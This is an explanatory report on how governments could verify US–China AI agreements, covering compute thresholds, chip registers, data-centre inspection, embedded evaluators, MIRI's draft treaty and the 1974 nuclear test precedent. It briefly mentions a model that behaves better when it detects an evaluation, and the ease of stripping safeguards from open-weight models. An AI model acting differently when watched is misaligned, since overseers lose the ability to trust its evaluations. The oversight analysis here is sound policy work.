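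Checking compliance with an incident channel means checking whether each government reports its incidents. Test calls show whether the line works, but not whether a government has left an incident unreported. The other side learns of an unreported incident only if a victim, a journalist or an intelligence agency uncovers it. The two governments could meet once a year to compare the warnings they received with the incidents that came to light later. In mid-November 2026, with the channel not yet open, senior officials were still contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

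Limits on training or release need much more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, reduces the task to three questions in MIRI's *Summary* (2026): where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break it into four claims that an inspector would have to confirm:

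1. The developer really did the training it declared.
2. The declared model, data and code meet the rules.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

A violator would pick whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the whole system is only as strong as its weakest check. If three of the checks each catch nine violations in ten and the fourth catches one in three, the chance of detection is about one in three. Adding a second, independent method to the weak check, also with a one-in-three chance, raises this to 1 − (2/3)² = 56 per cent. For this reason, Baker and colleagues recommend several methods for each claim.

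*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates which agreements states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | At once (2025) | After five years' work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
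| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A cap on training limits what data centres may compute. On this estimate, governments that want one around 2030 have to start paying for the equipment years before they agree on the cap.

### How many chips a run needs

An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In a large training run it might achieve 40 per cent of that. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip therefore performs

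10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations

A run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 such chips for 100 days, and a run of 10^24 needs about 290. If each chip, with its server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the larger run draws around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. It needs a purpose-built site with a large power connection, which satellites and electricity companies can detect. The smaller run draws 0.4 megawatts, no more than a large office building, and its 37 servers would fit in one room.

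An agreement with a threshold of 10^26 would therefore involve a limited number of conspicuous sites. At 10^24, inspectors would have to account for small groups of chips in universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. Existing estimates are much too rough for that. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million, enough for 45 simultaneous runs of 10^26.

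Better algorithms make compliance harder to check every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model of the same ability would need fewer chips each year, even if chips got no faster.

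| Years from now | Chips to match today's 10^26 model in 100 days | Chips to match today's 10^24 model in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29,000 | 290 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 96 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 32 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 11 |
| 4 | 360 | 4 |

A threshold fixed at 10^26 would thus permit steadily more capable models. Holding the capability limit constant would mean dividing the threshold by three every year and inspecting more sites each time. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

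Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement is likely to hold back a given level of ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

### The main methods compared

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods by how much they require of the suspected country. National technical means need little or no access. Other methods need the country's permission, and some need rules about hardware. The table covers the main methods, along with two that rely on people.

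| Method | What it measures | Secrets it exposes | Readiness | What it cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National technical means | Buildings, power supply, intelligence about projects | Whatever the other side manages to collect | In use | Most of what the chips compute |
| Chip register and location checks | Who holds which chips, and where | The size and location of a country's computing power | Registration could start soon; location checks need secure chips | What a chip is doing |
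| Data-centre inspection | Numbers of chips, wiring, signs of tampering | Layout, capacity, other work on the site | Familiar from other fields | Software run between visits |
| Re-running recorded workloads | Whether the declared training produced the declared model | Model, data and code, unless the test site is secure | Research | Training nobody declared |
| On-chip mechanisms | What the chip ran | Little, if the security holds | Some features exist; robust versions do not | Chips without the feature |
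| Embedded evaluators | How a laboratory trains and tests its models | A great deal | Beginning at Anthropic | Work outside their access |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Little, if the questions are narrow | Could start quickly | Projects limited to a few loyal people |

### Finding and counting chips

Satellites can spot a large data centre under construction, and infrared images show the heat it gives off. Intelligence agencies can learn more from people and intercepted messages. These methods suit the first years of an agreement because a government can use them without asking for permission. But a data centre used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to serve customers.

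A chip register would start at the factory, since very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Owners would report when they sold, moved or scrapped a chip, and inspectors would visit a random sample to check that the chips were where the register said. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and 29,000 of them are missing. A random check of 300 chips is almost certain to find at least one missing. If only 290 are missing, the same check has about an 8 per cent chance of finding one, and inspectors would have to examine more than 10,000 chips to reach 95 per cent. Sampling therefore works well for a training threshold of 10^26 operations but badly for one of 10^24, which can be reached with far fewer chips. It also doesn't cover chips sold before the register began, which inspectors would have to find by other means.

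Location checks could reduce the number of visits. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs a reply with a built-in secret key. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. That may be enough to show that the chip has not left a region, but it won't identify the building. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 proposed location checks for exported chips. China would have reason to see these checks as American tracking unless both countries' chips carried them and both countries could examine how they worked.

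### Inside the data centre

Inspectors could count the servers in a data center, compare the building with its plans, and install cameras and seals, much as IAEA inspectors do in nuclear plants. To monitor what happens between visits, they could also install network taps, which record samples of the data that chips send each other, and power meters, which show how heavily the chips are being used.

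Harack and colleagues think governments might design, build and install such devices after as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because a precise system might need a device for every chip, or millions in total, and the best taps would require changes to the equipment that connects the chips. The two views are compatible if the estimate of several months is for a narrow early system, and Harack and colleagues do say that the cost and time of wide deployment are uncertain.

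The accuracy of power meters also limits these checks. If meters can account for the work of 100,000 chips only to within 5 per cent, the activity of up to 5,000 chips could go unexplained. That is a sixth of the chips needed for a training run of 10^26 operations, but enough for about 17 runs of 10^24.

Re-running a workload gives more specific evidence. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model. An inspector chooses two consecutive copies at random, repeats the training from the first with the recorded data and code, and checks whether the result is close to the second. Repeating 1 per cent of a run of 10^26 operations takes 10^24, so the inspector would still need about 290 chips for 100 days. The match is only approximate, and Baker and colleagues list reliable tests for false records among the unsolved research problems.

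This method would normally give the inspector everything a competitor wants. To avoid this, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together. No such centre exists for AI. During training, the developer would give the other side a short digital fingerprint of each saved copy of the model, without revealing the copy's contents. It would later bring the copy itself to the centre, where a computer would confirm that the fingerprint matches and run the test, and only the result would leave the building.

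With on-chip mechanisms, the chip itself would keep the record. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. Confidential computing lets two parties combine private data for an agreed calculation without seeing each other's data. A chip with both features could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model.

Baker and colleagues describe only one working trial, which used features of this kind. In it, Britain's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The trial shows that a government can test a company's model this way when both want the test to succeed. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work between rivals, since Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions of these features.

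Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. New mechanisms would need several years to reach a useful share of the world's chips. Buyers also have to trust the maker because, as Harack and colleagues explain, nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese officials would therefore have trouble ruling out hidden functions in an Nvidia chip, and American officials would have the same trouble with a Huawei chip.

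### People on the inside

*Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, in The Indian Express, describes Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who could follow training as it happens. Under the proposal, extra checks would begin when a model showed specified dangerous abilities. Such monitoring could reveal problems that a test at release would miss, such as a model that behaves better when it detects an evaluation.

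Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, and some services need a security assessment before launch. But Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Chinese rules do not provide for independent evaluators to work inside laboratories on an ongoing basis. A recent Chinese safety framework recommends, but does not require, that developers validate safety during training.

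Embedded evaluators would do little to build trust between the United States and China if each country appointed its own. Beijing has no reason to believe an American evaluator at Anthropic, and Washington is unlikely to admit a Chinese one. The evaluators could at least answer the same questions in both countries, so that each government could see what the other had asked and where the answers were vague.

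Whistleblower programmes rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues. An agreement could give staff regular private meetings with inspectors and rewards for accurate reports. Inspectors could also interview staff on narrow subjects. These methods need no new hardware, so they are among the quickest to set up. They are least reliable when a government orders the violation and watches the people involved, and they will weaken if AI takes over much of the work.

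### Why more checking can mean less trust

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* is less hopeful, noting that even harmless-looking compliance data could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Better analysis would help inspectors catch violations, but also infer things they were never meant to learn. An inspected country must also think about what a rival could extract from stored records years later.

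One way to limit what an inspection reveals is to agree in advance exactly what information will leave the data centre, and to let the inspected side see it first. A statement that a training run used fewer than 10^26 operations reveals less than a month of power readings would. The receiving government must then trust the equipment that produced the statement, so the negotiation would also have to cover how that equipment is designed and made.

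Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. The numbers of inspections Moscow and Washington would accept in 1963 were political judgements, as War on the Rocks observes, and no instrument could have settled the difference. On AI, the United States currently favours secrecy. After the September summit, Trump said the country was leading and "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A leader who expects to keep a long lead sees inspections mostly as a disadvantage.

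### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is among the most complete designs for a verified limit. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. They think reaching that point might take decades.

The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the computation used to train R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Existing models would stay in use.

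Coalition members would search for existing chips, track new ones from the factory and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the rate worked out above, 16 chips could perform 10^22 operations, the level at which a run needs approval, in 18 days. They would take about five years to reach 10^24, the level at which runs are banned.

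Better algorithms would shorten those five years. On the 3× trend, in less than three years 16 chips could match today's 10^24 model with 100 days of training. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the checks. Scher and colleagues believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so they could be tracked through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Self-driving cars and other specialised uses would remain legal.

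Other states could join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. The council could admit those with particular power or influence over AI development, though Scher and colleagues want few enough members to keep the rules easy to change. Outsiders would face export controls, then sanctions and possibly stronger measures. Scher and colleagues argue that a US–China deal alone would gain only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

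Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, and burden industry and financial markets, and that inspections might leak secrets. A government could also abuse its powers to monitor researchers and computing, although they consider the present race a greater authoritarian danger. They say that political support does not yet exist, and they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

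The methods that Baker and colleagues reviewed are meant for thousands of chips running for months, and they warn that checking smaller groups of chips could intrude on consumer hardware. MIRI's limit of 16 chips is far below that scale. Baker and colleagues do say that rules on chip production and some research could make an agreement last longer, though with serious drawbacks. Fist and colleagues want any intervention to target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid creating a regulator that a few companies could use to their advantage. A ban covering models smaller than R1 would be hard to defend under the first condition.

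Through the council, two countries could change the rules that require others, such as France or India, to admit inspectors and restrict their researchers. The draft lets these two founders share that power later but gives other countries no right to it. The objections to the IAEA's first draft in 1955 suggest that those countries would demand such a right before signing.

### The 1974 test limit and the joint experiment

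In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they would respect the limit, but neither ratified the treaty for 16 years, largely because they could not agree on how to measure the explosions.

Each side estimated the size of the other's tests from distant earthquake sensors. The hard rock at the main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmitted the shock better than the rock in Nevada, by around 0.4 on the magnitude scale. A tenfold increase in explosive power raises the magnitude by only about 0.8, so an analyst who used the Nevada figures would overestimate a Soviet test by a factor of

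10^(0.4/0.8) ≈ 3.2

A legal nuclear test of 150 kilotons could look like one of nearly 500. During the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit, while many seismologists thought the difference in rock explained the readings. In 1986 private American scientists, working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, placed sensors near Semipalatinsk and began collecting better data.

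The governments carried out their Joint Verification Experiment in August and September 1988. Each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's experts measured the blast. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. Instruments recorded how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable, which gave the power of the explosion without revealing the weapon's design. In June 1990 the two presidents signed new rules that allowed such measurements for tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons and site inspections for those planned to exceed 35. The treaty came into force that December.

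The political will predated the experiment. Gorbachev already wanted arms control, and the Reagan administration had wanted direct measurement for years. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification throughout its history. But after the experiment, officials who wanted the treaty could tell sceptical legislators that both methods had worked at both sites.

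A comparable AI experiment could use a small public model rather than a secret one. Each government could train the model on its own chips while the other's experts measured power use and re-ran part of the work. Because Nvidia and Huawei chips differ, the results would help show how much computing a given power reading represents on each. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers, calls for research on verification that both countries can trust. Fist and colleagues also favour speeding up this technology, although they are unsure whether slowing AI would be worthwhile. The research is a good subject for the US–China dialogue because it is useful even to a government that has not decided whether to slow AI.

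Monitoring of nuclear tests later spread far beyond the two rivals. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories in 89 countries. They measure vibrations in the ground, sea and air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. Every signatory can receive the data, including countries with no spy satellites. Most of the network was running by 2025, and it had detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

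The network depends on signals that cross borders without anyone's permission, and AI training produces no similar signals. A shared centre could still collect commercial satellite images and data on chip shipments and electricity, and give smaller countries an independent view of where large data centres are.

### From two parties to many

In a two-party agreement, each state inspects the other. If each of 30 states inspected the other 29, there would be 870 inspecting relationships, so a larger agreement needs a common inspectorate. Panda distinguishes IAEA inspections, which check civilian programmes within a state, from arms-control checks, which states carry out on each other under rules they have negotiated. A global AI agreement might need both, with the inspectorate covering ordinary data centres while the United States and China negotiated special arrangements for military ones.

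In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews the IAEA's tools one by one as a guide to what an AI inspectorate could use. The agency's staffing may be harder to copy than its tools. Most people who understand frontier training work, or recently worked, for the companies that would be inspected, and many come from the United States or China. A neutral body would have to train others and limit how soon its inspectors could take jobs in the industry. It might also have to check more than hardware. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board counts checking whether developers conducted safety tests properly as part of AI verification.

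When a data centre is in a third country, it can be unclear who is responsible for compliance. An American company might own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese developer. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring both the cloud provider and the host government to report violations, so that failing to report would count against them. The host must also let inspectors in. Malaysia might refuse a team sent by the United States or China but accept an international one.

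The United States has begun to build a network of such hosts for its own purposes. India, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are among the signatories of the November 2026 supply-chain declaration. The declaration stresses cooperation in enforcing each signatory's rules on sensitive technology, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). The signatories' customs and ownership records could support a chip register, but China would want to check the records itself before relying on them.

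Unequal intelligence capabilities are harder to fix. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence agencies could rely on the United States to expose Chinese violations, and on China to expose American ones. This works while the two remain rivals. If they found it convenient to overlook each other's violations, other countries might never know. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, but their claims can also be wrong. In early 2003, IAEA inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, contrary to US claims. An AI inspectorate would need the right to receive such tips and the means to check them.

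Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, limit what any of these checks can do. A chip register can help inspectors find the cluster that trained such a model, and evaluators can test it before release. After release, people can run copies on ordinary hardware in any country, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than training it. Neither inspectors nor the developer can recall the copies. An agreement that covers such models therefore has to require its main test before publication and bind every country with a laboratory able to train one.
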